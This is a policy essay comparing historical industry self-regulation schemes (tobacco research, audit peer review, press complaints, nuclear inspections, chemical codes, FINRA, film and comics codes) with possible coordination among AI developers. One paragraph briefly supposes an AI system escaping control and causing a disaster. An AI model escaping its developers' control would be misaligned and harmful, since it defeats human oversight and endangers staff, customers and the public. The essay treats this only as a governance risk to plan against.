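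Cigarettes harmed the industry's own customers, but this did not make the companies more careful, because lung cancer takes decades to appear and a smoker cannot tell which cigarettes caused it. Customers can discipline an industry only if they know about the harm, and the manufacturers funded much of the research that might have revealed it. AI developers likewise know far more about their unreleased models than anyone else. A joint research body could spread that knowledge, but the tobacco committee shows that promising independent scientists achieves little if the industry controls the body that employs them.

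### Audit firms that reviewed each other

By 2001 five accounting firms, known as the Big Five, audited most of the large public companies in the United States. They belonged to a self-regulation scheme that the accountants' professional association had set up in 1977 with the support of the leading firms. The association created it as an alternative to legislation after hearings in Congress raised the prospect of federal regulation.

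The accounting profession regulated itself mainly through peer review. The Public Oversight Board's *Annual Report* (2002) describes this as a process in which other accountants assess a firm's quality controls and test whether the firm follows them. The board oversaw the scheme, and its five members were there to represent the public interest. GAO's report to Congress, *The Accounting Profession* (2002), notes that firms joined the scheme voluntarily.

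The scheme ended after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose accounts had hidden its true condition. In January 2002 Harvey Pitt, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, proposed a new private regulator for auditors. Bowsher, the chairman of the Public Oversight Board, complained that Pitt had consulted the Big Five about the plan but not the board. AccessWDUN reported that Pitt had represented Big Five firms as a lawyer before he took office. Three days after Pitt's announcement, the board voted unanimously to dissolve itself. Bowsher (2002) told Pitt that the members felt they "had no other recourse".

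Congress went further than Pitt with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002. The Act created a statutory board to oversee auditors and barred them from selling certain consulting services to the companies they audit. By then, a jury had convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice, and the firm gave up all audit work by the end of August (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

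The weak premise in this case was that a few firms will police each other well because they can easily observe each other. Few firms were large enough to review a Big Five firm, so a reviewer could expect to be reviewed by one of the same few firms. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a harsh reviewer as well as a cheat. This design flaw does not prove that anyone went easy on Andersen. The reviews also covered a firm's system of controls, and a firm with a sound system on paper can still approve one important client's false accounts.

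The audit firms fit the pattern of harm to outsiders less well than the car makers do. Enron's investors lost money first, but the scandal then destroyed Andersen and ended self-regulation for the other four firms. Auditors depend on their credibility, so the industry had strong reason to prevent such a scandal. But Andersen earned fees from Enron every year, while the damage to the profession's reputation came later and also hurt Andersen's rivals. Shared reputation, which Trout expects to make AI developers careful, did not protect the audit industry from one member's conduct.

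Concentration also gave the firms more influence with the government than their supervisor had. An official who wants to change the rules for an industry of five firms can call all of them.

### Newspapers and the Press Complaints Commission

Around eight companies published Britain's national newspapers in 2011. Since 1991 the press had regulated itself through the Press Complaints Commission, which heard complaints under a code written by editors. The commission had replaced the Press Council (O'Callaghan, *The Leveson Report*, 2013).

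Reporters at the *News of the World* had been listening to people's voicemail messages to find stories. In 2009 the *Guardian* reported that the practice was more widespread than the *News of the World* had admitted, and the Press Complaints Commission responded with a report criticising the *Guardian*. Two years later the public learned that one of the victims was a murdered teenager, and the government set up an inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Justice Leveson. Its report, *An inquiry into the culture, practices and ethics of the press*, was the seventh on the press that a British government had commissioned in less than 70 years.

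Northern & Shell, the large publisher that owned the *Daily Express* and the *Daily Star*, had already left the commission. It told the Leveson Inquiry that it had lost confidence in the commission's independence. The inquiry accepted that this explanation might be partly self-serving but found the loss of confidence easy to understand. The editor of the *Financial Times* testified that the commission had lost its credibility because of the 2009 report.

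The Leveson Inquiry concluded that the industry had dominated the commission. Newspapers influenced the choice of its chairman through the body that funded it, and serving editors sat on both the commission and the committee responsible for the code. The inquiry also treated Northern & Shell's departure as proof that the system could not cover even the major national groups.

Each departure weakens a voluntary scheme more when the scheme has few members. If one of fifty equal members leaves, the scheme still covers 98 percent of the industry, but if one of eight leaves, it covers less than 88 percent. Eight publishers are easier to negotiate with than fifty, but each is more valuable as a member and can demand more for staying. When one publisher did leave, the other large groups stayed, but the public could see a national newspaper operating outside the rules with no obvious harm to itself.

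Most of the people the newspapers harmed were neither publishers nor customers. Readers bought the stories from the intercepted messages, so the market rewarded the newspapers that behaved worst. A publisher that obeyed the code risked losing sales to one that did not, and the same publishers controlled the commission.

### Harm to outsiders

Firms in these industries cooperated when it was profitable. Like the participants in the laboratory markets, the car makers and cigarette companies kept the gains from their agreements, because delaying pollution controls and casting doubt on the dangers of smoking raised their own profits. Cleaner air and honest research would have cost them money and benefited other people, and having few firms in the industry did not make them more willing to accept that cost. Concentration makes an industry better able to pursue its common interest, so it helps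 the public only to the extent that the industry itself suffers from the harm it causes.

AI developers would suffer from some of the harms their systems cause but not others. If a system escaped control and caused a disaster, its developer's staff, customers and shareholders would be among the victims. Smog never harmed those groups so directly. Competitors who all fear such a disaster have a reason to restrain each other. They have much less reason to act jointly against fraud that criminals commit with their models, or against the loss of other people's jobs, because outsiders suffer nearly all of the harm. An agreement between a few developers is therefore more believable on loss of control than on misuse. Even on loss of control, a developer might underrate the danger because its own product is the source.

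### Whether outside pressure was too weak

A defender of self-regulation can reply that these industries faced too little pressure. Cusumano and colleagues emphasised a credible threat of government regulation, and without one a firm has little reason to regulate itself.

The car makers provide some evidence for the reply, because they faced more pressure in California than in the rest of the country. California passed the first state laws on smog from cars in 1959. New cars there had the crankcase device from the 1961 models, and new cars elsewhere in the country had it from the 1963 models. The same companies, under the same pact, sold cars in both places. California also had the worst smog, so its drivers may have cared more, but regulators seem a more likely cause of the earlier introduction than customers.

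The other industries had weaker opponents. When Congress first required a health warning on cigarettes, in 1965, it chose a mild one for packs and none for advertisements, as the industry's lawyers had recommended. British newspapers had faced threats of regulation before, and the threats had passed. *The history of press inquiries* describes Leveson's account of a cycle in which a crisis of public trust leads to an inquiry that recommends stronger controls, though it questions how well the evidence fits that account. Leveson's own inquiry ended in much the same way. Street, Harker and Cross report in *Why Have the Leveson Inquiry's Recommendations not Been Implemented in Full* that Parliament created a legal framework for a new system, but newspapers were able to choose in-house regulation or a modified version of the old commission.

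The effect of a threat depends on how the self-regulator responds to it. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models this response for professions such as stockbroking. In the model, a self-regulatory organisation decides how likely it is to investigate a member for fraud and how heavily to punish the guilty, and members then compete for customers. Because the organisation serves its members, it chooses laxer enforcement than customers would want.

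Lax enforcement pays even if every member stays honest. Suppose a broker could gain 10 by cheating a client. If an investigation caught him, he would pay a penalty of 40 and also lose his profit on the account, w. With a probability p of investigation, he stays honest if

p(40 + w) ≥ 10.

When p is 25 percent, the penalty alone deters him, and competition can push w down to zero. When p is 10 percent, clients can trust him only if w is at least 60, because a smaller loss would not deter him. Clients therefore cannot safely bargain for a lower fee, so weak enforcement protects the profits of members who otherwise compete.

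Now suppose the government can enforce the rules itself, at a higher cost than the self-regulator, and will step in when clients' overpayment exceeds that cost. The self-regulator will tighten its enforcement just enough to keep the government out. In the table, which uses invented figures, clients would pay at most 60 before giving up on brokers.

| Government's cost of enforcing the rules, per client | Chance of investigation by the self-regulator | Broker's protected profit per client |
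|---|---|---|
| No threat of intervention | 10% | 60 |
| 15 | 18% | 15 |
| 5 | 22% | 5 |

The government never acts in this example, but the threat that it might removes most of the protected profit. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* tested the prediction of DeMarzo and colleagues in a laboratory experiment and found that it held for the parameters tested. Oversight by a less efficient government still offset much of the market power that self-regulation gave the members.

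This supports the reply but also limits it. Pressure improves self-regulation, but only up to the point where the government would lose interest. The German car makers similarly indicated to each other that none would aim above the legal minimum. The auditors created peer review in 1977 to keep Congress away, and it satisfied Congress for 25 years. On this account, the quality of self-regulation depends on how well the government could do the job itself. A government with few people able to inspect a frontier AI model would be like one with a high cost in the table, so developers would not need to do much to keep it out.

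A weak self-regulator may also be worse than none. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) presents a later model in which a self-regulator's investigations can replace the penalty that a bad reputation would otherwise impose, leaving its members better off and their customers worse off.

Both models concern customers who can refuse to hire a broker. Los Angeles residents could not avoid smog by buying a different car, and the people whose messages reporters intercepted had no contract with a newspaper to cancel. When the victims are outsiders, the self-regulator does not risk losing their business, so nearly all of the discipline must come from the threat of government action.

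## Self-regulation in industries with many firms

Nuclear power, chemicals and stockbroking in the United States each have dozens to thousands of firms, and each has run a self-regulation scheme for decades. So an industry can start and maintain a scheme without being concentrated. But whether the scheme changes how firms behave depends on what substitutes for having few firms.

### Nuclear operators

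American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect each other's nuclear plants. In March 1980 its leaders described their progress to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to the transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), about 64 companies with plants running or under construction were eligible to fund INPO. By then, 54 had paid and none had refused. If all 64 had been the same size, the industry's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) would have been about 156.

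*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain how such a scattered industry came together. Before the accident, each company behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, the companies saw that an accident at one plant would hurt every operator, so the worst-run company was a threat to the rest.

Having many firms can strengthen this motive, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each of 64 operators has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year, and an accident anywhere would ruin them all. The chance of ruin is 1 − 0.999^64, or 6.2 percent. An operator that made its own plants perfectly safe would reduce that only to 6.1 percent. Nearly all the danger to each operator comes from the others, so each has good reason to want the others inspected.

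No operator was likely to meet Olson's condition for funding INPO alone, and any of them could have left the cost of the inspections to the others. But the dues were low. A company with one site and two reactors owed about $117,000 towards the first year's budget of $11 million. The industry was also creating an insurer that would pay for replacement electricity after an accident, at about $2 million a week for the first year and $1 million a week for the second. INPO's leaders told the NRC that they expected continued coverage to eventually depend on INPO's inspections.

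The link between INPO's ratings and insurance premiums became its strongest hold over its members. The U.S. commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* explains that the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges lower premiums for plants with good INPO ratings. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and none has ever tried.

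By then 26 utilities ran all the country's nuclear plants. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people, a third of whom came from other utilities just for that inspection. It graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president read out the grades to the 26 chief executives in private, and the head of any company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

If a company still did not respond, INPO could raise the matter with its chief executive and then its board, and finally suspend its membership, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). INPO had never suspended a member, but it noted that suspension would make insurance harder to obtain.

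The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was the best-known test of these powers. INPO found declining performance there in December 1984 and gave the plant its lowest grade after an inspection a year later. The grade rose one step in late 1986. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. In a letter the following January, INPO's president told the board of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its corporate leadership was responsible, and he asked for copies to go to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC and accepted management's responsibility. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

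The spill commission treats this as the moment when INPO proved its power, and credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. The letter, however, traces the shutdown to six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to improve conduct in the control room. They reported the operators to the NRC after complaints to management had failed. INPO had identified the problem years earlier, but the plant was still running more than a year after receiving the lowest grade, and the reactors stopped only when the government ordered it. INPO did help to remove the executives.

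The industry's record improved. INPO reports that a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 percent and most plants had no such shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and they do not show how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout. Outsiders also cannot check INPO's judgements, because its members agreed to keep inspection results confidential, although its first president had told the NRC in 1980 that he expected them to be public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of not being rigorous enough at some plants and asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

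Nuclear operators also had less to lose from safety than most firms. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a more reliable plant is also more profitable. After Three Mile Island, the president urged the agencies that set electricity prices to let companies recover their safety spending promptly. The companies could therefore hope to pass the cost on to their customers, while an AI developer that delays a model has no assurance of recovering the cost. Nuclear operators also competed with each other much less than AI developers do.

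### Chemical makers

Chemical companies had a similar reason to cooperate but less power to make each other comply. After a leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry launched Responsible Care, a programme of health, safety and environmental codes, in Canada in 1985. The programme spread to the United States a few years later. The American trade association hoped, among other things, to cut pollution more cheaply than government regulation would, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004).

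Barnett and King studied whether an accident at one chemical company harms the others. The Tuck School of Business, where King taught, describes the results in *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. After each accident in the industry, the share prices of other companies with related operations also fell. These losses became much smaller once Responsible Care began, so investors apparently believed it worked.

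Pollution data did not support that belief. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that they had sampled 1,500 chemical companies and adjusted for plant size and product type. Members of Responsible Care were improving their pollution control, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Lenox said that the programme cost its members little and could not enforce its rules.

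A slower rate of improvement does not prove that the programme made anyone worse. Members may have made the easy improvements earlier, or the programme may have attracted firms that were bad at improving. Suppose membership costs 2 in dues and brings a better reputation, which is worth 10 to a heavy polluter and 4 to a clean firm, which has less to repair. Obeying the code would cost the polluter another 15 but would cost the clean firm nothing, because the clean firm already complies.

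| Firm | Gain from joining if nobody enforces the code | Gain from joining if members must obey |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy polluter | 8 | −7 |
| Clean firm | 2 | 2 |

Without enforcement, both firms join, and the polluter gains more. If the public then discovers that members are no cleaner than other companies, membership loses value, and the clean firm is the first to leave. Lenox and Nash (2003) looked for this pattern in four trade-association programmes and found that programmes without explicit sanctions could attract the more polluting firms, and that a threat of expulsion seemed to help prevent this.

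The spill commission gives a more favourable account, noting that the American association can expel members and citing research which found that pressure from the heads of leading firms did more than formal penalties to secure compliance. Such pressure may well have existed, but King and Lenox found that members still improved more slowly than the rest of the industry. In a later article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argued that effective programmes rely on outside coercion, such as the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

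Responsible Care may have weakened the motive behind it. If investors stop punishing the whole industry for one company's accident, the other companies have less reason to police that company. This resembles the later model by DeMarzo and colleagues, in which a self-regulator's activity replaces the penalty of a bad reputation. King worries that such schemes "may gain undue credence with stakeholders and regulators".

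### Stockbrokers

The law requires all of the more than 3,000 American brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, which succeeded the National Association of Securities Dealers in 2007, so their self-regulation does not depend on the firms having a shared fate. Thomas observes that FINRA's rules therefore govern at least one side of virtually every securities transaction in the country. FINRA can impose fines and permanent bars, suspend a firm, or order it to repay its customers.

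Compulsory membership solves the free-rider problem that weakened Responsible Care. A careful broker does not lose business to a rival that has stayed outside the rules, and every member pays towards enforcement. Industry fees give FINRA a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the budget of its government supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA can also change its rules fairly quickly. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and approval in advance, which often takes a few months.

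Supervision is still harder when an industry has many firms. FINRA's budget is about $430,000 per member. INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million was about $3.8 million per utility, though a utility with several reactors is far larger than most brokers. INPO can also gather every chief executive in one room. Thomas gives Bernie Madoff as an example of a broker who escaped notice among so many others. Madoff ran an enormous investment fraud for years, and FINRA created an office for whistleblowers after it collapsed.

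In another scandal, Nasdaq dealers profited together at their customers' expense. Share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, and in 1994 economists reported that dealers were avoiding the odd eighths in many large stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. The dealers' own association ran the market. The SEC later required more diverse governing boards, with some seats reserved for the public. Compulsory membership had put every dealer under the association's rules but had not made the association willing to act against a practice that benefited its members.

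Critics also complain that FINRA is not transparent enough, that it has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects, and that people under investigation lack the protection against self-incrimination that they would have in a government investigation. Thomas, who wants a similar body for AI, reports that the SEC has compared this model with alternatives and consistently found that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture by the industry. But the SEC has an interest in keeping FINRA, since it would otherwise have to do much of FINRA's work itself.

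From 2004 the SEC also ran a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman closed it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had underestimated their exposure to a fall in house prices. The financial crisis had many causes, but the programme was ineffective even though it involved a much smaller group of firms.

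### What each substitute needs

Sanctions work only if the penalty is worse for a firm than complying. INPO could rely on the insurer to make it so, and FINRA relies on the law. A chemical company that left Responsible Care could keep selling chemicals. Having many members can make the threat of expulsion more credible, because losing one reduces the scheme's coverage only slightly. A small group of AI developers might be unwilling to expel a member, especially a leading firm, because the scheme would lose too much of its coverage.

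Someone must also be able to see what members are doing. Nuclear plants stand at fixed sites and use a few known designs, so an engineer from one company can judge another's plant without learning many commercial secrets. The spill commission doubted that offshore drillers would open their facilities as readily, because their technology varies more and they compete with each other. AI developers resemble the drillers in this respect. They might accept inspectors from an independent body more easily than engineers on loan from a rival.

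Compulsory membership requires a law that specifies who must join and a supervisor strong enough to overrule the members. The supervisor may be tempted to do less if the private body seems to be doing well. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. INPO had known of serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant long before the NRC closed it, which is a reason for caution about reducing inspections.

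Shared fate can restrain an industry of many firms only if each firm has something to lose from another's accident. Newcomers often have less to lose. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a system designed for larger plants. An INPO executive said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that many of the companies INPO has had little contact with are developing very small reactors. INPO is talking to many other newcomers, and some will probably join when they need insurance. Until then, the established operators could suffer from an accident at a company that their inspectors have no right to visit.

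## How content codes collapsed when new firms entered

A content code is a set of rules about what an industry's products or advertisements may show. American film studios, comic-book publishers, television broadcasters and distillers each ran one for decades. The codes relied on a chokepoint, a stage of supply or distribution that a few parties control and producers must pass through. A newcomer that found a way round it could ignore the code. Newcomers did much to weaken the film and comics codes this way, but a lawsuit ended the television code, and a leading member broke the distillers' code.

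| Code | Chokepoint | What broke it | Time from the break to the code's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, enforced from 1934 | The big studios' distribution and theatres | Independent and foreign films, after the studios lost their theatres in a 1948 ruling | 20 years |
| Comics, from 1954 | Wholesalers supplying newsstands | Specialist shops, from the early 1970s | Nearly 40 years |
| Television, from 1952 | National networks and licensed stations | An antitrust suit filed in 1979 | Under 4 years |
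| Liquor advertising, radio from 1936 and television from 1948 | Broadcasters, which the distillers did not control | One distiller's commercials in 1996 | 5 months |

### Hollywood's Production Code

The studios adopted their Production Code in 1930, promising that no film would lower its viewers' morals. Eight companies already dominated Hollywood, and the five largest also owned theatre chains, as the historian Koppes explains in *Show Stoppers*. Despite this concentration, the studios broke the code. Weekly attendance fell from an estimated 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, and each studio made racier films to win customers back, even though these films put the whole industry at risk. A studio that disagreed with the code's reviewers could appeal to a jury of executives from other studios. The jury usually sided with the studio because each member might soon need the same favour.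 The big audit firms that reviewed each other had a similar incentive to be lenient.

In 1934 the studios' trade association kept the rules but changed how it enforced them. A new Production Code Administration (PCA) read scripts before filming and gave each acceptable film a seal. The big studios' distributors would not handle a film without the seal, and a studio that released one faced a $25,000 fine. Appeals went to the association's board in New York and rarely succeeded. Koppes writes that the PCA brought "the order that every cartel needs to survive".

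The eight companies that had evaded the code for four years now largely obeyed it, so the number of firms cannot explain the change. The seal may not explain all of it either, because the studios faced the new penalties and the threat of Catholic boycotts at about the same time, and their effects are hard to separate. In 1933 the Catholic Church had founded the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to avoid films that the Church condemned. A boycott in Philadelphia cut receipts by 15 to 20 percent, mostly at neighbourhood theatres.

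The studios could make the seal valuable without owning most theatres. In 1945 the five largest had interests in 3,137 of the country's 18,076 theatres, or 17 percent, according to the court opinion excerpted in Digital History's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc*. But in the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, at least 70 percent of the first-run theatres, which showed new films first, had ties to these studios. Koppes estimates that the studios' chains took between 50 and 80 percent of all theatre revenue.

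If theatres with a share r of revenue refuse a film, the others must earn 1/(1 − r) times their usual amount for its producer to break even. They must earn five times as much when r is 80 percent and twice as much when r is 50 percent. If r falls to 20 percent, they need only 1.25 times as much, which the film might achieve with a little notoriety.

In practice, films without a seal could still reach theatres. In 1946 Howard Hughes's company sued the Motion Picture Association of America over advertisements for his western *The Outlaw*. The company claimed that more than 90 percent of theatres refused films without a seal. In *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc.*, Judge Bright (1946) found no proof of this and noted that many films without a seal were showing around the country. He also thought that the distributors' pledge to handle only approved films was a reasonable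 restraint, if it was a restraint at all.

Two years later, the studios lost a much larger case, *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.* (1948), in which the government accused the five largest of conspiring to restrain and monopolise trade in films. After the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling, those five had to give up their theatres, which took about a decade. The justices said the case concerned which theatres got the profitable first runs rather than what the public could see, so any damage to the code was a side effect. According to a Macmillan media textbook, the studios kept their control of distribution, while art houses showing foreign films gained an opening. The code therefore weakened even though a few large companies still dominated the industry.

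Koppes reports that foreign films rose from 19 percent of the major companies' features in 1946 to 43 percent in 1956. Television and other entertainment were also drawing people away, and weekly attendance had halved by the mid-1950s. The association had already weakened its claim about how many producers and distributors outside the major companies worked with the PCA. In the foreword reproduced in *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, it put the share at 99 percent from December 1944, but said only "the great majority" from January 1949.

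The best-known act of defiance came in 1953, when United Artists, one of the eight dominant companies, released *The Moon Is Blue* without a PCA seal. The PCA had refused the seal because the comedy, by the independent producer Otto Preminger, treated seduction and virginity lightly. United Artists temporarily left the association to avoid a fine for releasing it. Many theatres refused the film, but it broke box-office records where it played, according to *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, a history of film censorship in the 1950s. The case involved both entry and defection, since an outsider made the film and a member distributed it.

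Another unsealed film, the British *I Am a Camera*, followed in 1955, and United Artists announced it would release Preminger's film about drug addiction, *The Man with the Golden Arm*, without a seal. That August the PCA approved *Tea and Sympathy*, a drama involving adultery and suspected homosexuality, after resisting it for nearly two years. The historian Jerold Simmons suspects that the PCA's director compromised because the unsealed films threatened his authority. The association relaxed the code in 1956 and replaced it with age ratings in 1968.

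Ratings were easier for outsiders to accept than the code, because producers only had to label material that the code would have made them give up. Similarly, new AI developers might more readily accept a rule to publish safety tests than a rule to delay a model.

### The Comics Code

Comic-book publishers adopted a similar seal in 1954, when a Senate subcommittee was investigating whether comics encouraged juvenile crime. Reviewers at their new trade association checked each comic before publication. The publishers did not own newsstands, but many newsstand wholesalers refused comics without the seal. EC Comics, known for horror, soon abandoned most of its comics and turned its humour title *Mad* into a magazine, a format the code did not cover.

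Dell Comics never joined the code, although it claimed in 1953 to be the world's largest comics publisher, with sales of 26 million copies a month. It mostly sold family-friendly titles with licensed characters, which wholesalers carried without the seal. Despite Dell's market share, its absence did little harm to the code because it had little interest in publishing what the code banned. A small horror publisher with its own route to readers would have been a greater threat.

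In the early 1970s, the comics dealer Phil Seuling began arranging for publishers to supply specialist shops directly. The shops could not return unsold copies. They served committed readers, many of them adults, and had little reason to ask for the Comics Code seal. New publishers could now reach readers without the newsstand wholesalers, and established publishers could sell unapproved titles through the same shops.

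In 1971, before specialist comic shops became important, Marvel published three issues of *Spider-Man* about drug abuse without the Comics Code seal. Newsstands sold them, and the association that ran the code relaxed its rule on drugs that year. Marvel left the scheme in 2001, and DC and Archie, the last major publishers to use the seal, dropped it in January 2011. The code lasted nearly forty years after the specialist shops appeared but mattered less as sales moved to them, so a scheme's survival is weak evidence of its influence.

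### The Television Code

The National Association of Broadcasters introduced its Television Code in 1952, and about two-thirds of stations subscribed at the start. The code restricted sex, profanity and detailed depictions of criminal methods, and limited advertising. A station that broke the rules could lose the right to display the association's seal, a mild penalty. Stronger controls came from the three national networks, which supplied most of the popular programmes and had their own reviewers, and from every station's need to protect its federal licence.

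Cable channels needed neither a network nor a broadcast licence. Home Box Office (HBO) started in 1972, began distributing its signal by satellite in 1975, and showed films uncut. But only about a fifth of American homes with television had cable in 1980, and the three networks still had most of the evening audience.

The Justice Department sued the National Association of Broadcasters in 1979 over the advertising rules in its television code. The code capped the minutes of commercials in an hour and barred advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in one commercial shorter than a minute. The government argued that these rules restricted the supply of advertising time and raised its price. In March 1982 a federal judge held that the rule on unrelated products was illegal. The association suspended the whole code, settled the case later that year and dissolved the code in January 1983.

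The association dropped its rules on sex and violence even though the ruling did not require it to. Earlier litigation may have made it cautious. In 1976 another judge found that the federal regulator had unlawfully pressed broadcasters to reserve the early evening for family programmes, although a higher court later set that decision aside.

The Television Code ended mainly for legal reasons, since cable was still too small to have forced the association to abandon it. Cable would probably have weakened the code later, as unregulated channels took more of the audience. The networks kept their own reviewers after 1983, which suggests that advertisers and the licensing system had produced much of the effect credited to the code.

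### The distillers' advertising ban

American distillers agreed to keep liquor advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. Breaches were easy to detect because anyone could see or hear a broadcast commercial.

Brewers and winemakers had never accepted such a ban. They advertised on television, and sales of spirits fell during the 1980s. The distillers' rule covered only their own industry, but they also competed with brewers and winemakers for drinkers, so adding every distiller to the agreement would not have solved the problem.

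In June 1996 Seagram, one of the largest distillers, broke the industry's voluntary ban on television advertising by advertising its Crown Royal whisky on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. The distillers' trade association lifted the ban for all its members that November. The other distillers noticed the breach quickly, but this did little to protect the agreement because their obvious response was to advertise too, which they may have wanted to do anyway.

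The large broadcast networks continued to refuse liquor commercials. NBC decided in December 2001 to accept them but reversed its decision in March 2002 after protests. The networks held out longer than the distillers because they had their own viewers and politicians to consider. A chokepoint can thus preserve a restriction after producers have abandoned it, if whoever controls the chokepoint still has a reason to refuse.

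### Entry, public taste and court rulings

Another possible explanation for the decline of these codes is that public taste changed. *Censorship and Self-Regulation* points to the disruption of the Second World War and to the Kinsey reports on sexual behaviour, which made Americans more open about sex. Audiences had also wanted racy films in the early 1930s, though, and the studios supplied them until enforcement tightened. Public taste gave producers a reason to break the code in both periods, but by the 1950s it had become easier for them to reach an audience without approval.

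Public opinion also still had some force, but the Church's power to punish a film had become less predictable. In 1956 the Church condemned *Baby Doll*, a drama about a man and his nineteen-year-old bride, although the PCA had approved it. Its director, Elia Kazan, later admitted that the campaign had hurt the film and that it never made a profit. But condemnation probably increased the audience for *The Miracle*, an Italian film about a peasant woman who believes that a saint has made her pregnant.

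*The Miracle* also led to the most important free-speech ruling. In 1915 the Supreme Court had allowed governments to censor films, and in the early 1950s seven states still had censorship boards. The studios used their code partly to prevent more government censorship. In 1952, after New York had banned *The Miracle*, the Court ruled that the constitutional protection of free speech covered films. Later cases narrowed the legal grounds for censorship, and by 1965 only four state boards were still active. This gave the studios less reason to censor themselves.

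The 1952 ruling was partly a result of entry, so entry and court rulings were not wholly separate causes. Joseph Burstyn, who brought the case, was an independent distributor of foreign films. The major studios had never brought such a challenge, and Koppes argues that censorship helped them keep order among themselves.

The importance of the 1948 ruling is also open to dispute. According to EBSCO's *Hollywood Studio System Is Transformed*, the ruling was almost irrelevant by then, because falling audiences were already forcing an end to the large theatre chains. If so, the studios would have lost their theatres without it, though perhaps more slowly. Antitrust law would then have contributed less to the code's decline, but the loss of theatres would still be one reason for it.

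Free-speech law explains little about the decline of the comics code. Printed matter already had constitutional protection when the publishers adopted the code in 1954, and they needed no court ruling to depart from it in the 1970s. Changing tastes and new shops both weakened the code, since older readers wanted different stories and the shops could sell them. Marvel's *Spider-Man* issues show that changing tastes were already weakening it before the shops had much influence.

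A legal explanation is more plausible in the distillers' case. In May 1996, a month before Seagram's Texas commercial, the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island ban on advertising liquor prices. A government ban on liquor commercials was then less likely to survive in court, so the distillers had less to fear from ending their voluntary ban. But no new distiller had to enter the industry for the agreement to fail.

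The film and comics codes are the strongest evidence that controlling a chokepoint can matter more than the number of producers. The same few companies dominated Hollywood when it ignored its code, when it enforced the code and when it began to lose control. The Comics Code survived even though Dell stayed outside it. Specialist shops weakened the code while the largest remaining publishers were still members.

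### Chips, cloud computing and finance

AI developers can sell access to a model over the internet, so they do not depend on theatres or newsstands. The nearest equivalents to a chokepoint are therefore the advanced chips, rented computing power and money that a developer needs before it has a product.

Chip supply is the most concentrated of the three. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits on those chips. If any of these companies refused to supply a developer, the developer would struggle to find an alternative. But these companies make money by selling more, whereas a comics wholesaler lost little by refusing a few horror titles. They would probably turn away a large customer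 only if the law required it, as with the existing US export controls.

Chips also give their supplier less continuing control than theatres gave the studios. Producers needed theatres for every new film, so the studios could refuse an uncooperative producer each time. A developer that owns its chips can keep using them for years without Nvidia's permission.

Cloud computing is closer to the theatre system, because a provider can stop renting its machines to a customer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers. Google also builds frontier models, while Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. As in Hollywood, companies with a financial stake in some producers' work also control a facility that other producers need. They could enforce a common rule, but they could also use the rule to exclude a competitor, which raises an antitrust question.

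A cloud provider would also need a way to tell which developers to approve, as theatre managers did by looking for a seal, because it can see how much computing power a customer uses but may not know what the customer is training. An AI version of the seal would need someone to examine the plan before training and the model before release, much as the PCA read scripts and then watched finished films. The provider could then withhold computing power from a developer that had not passed.

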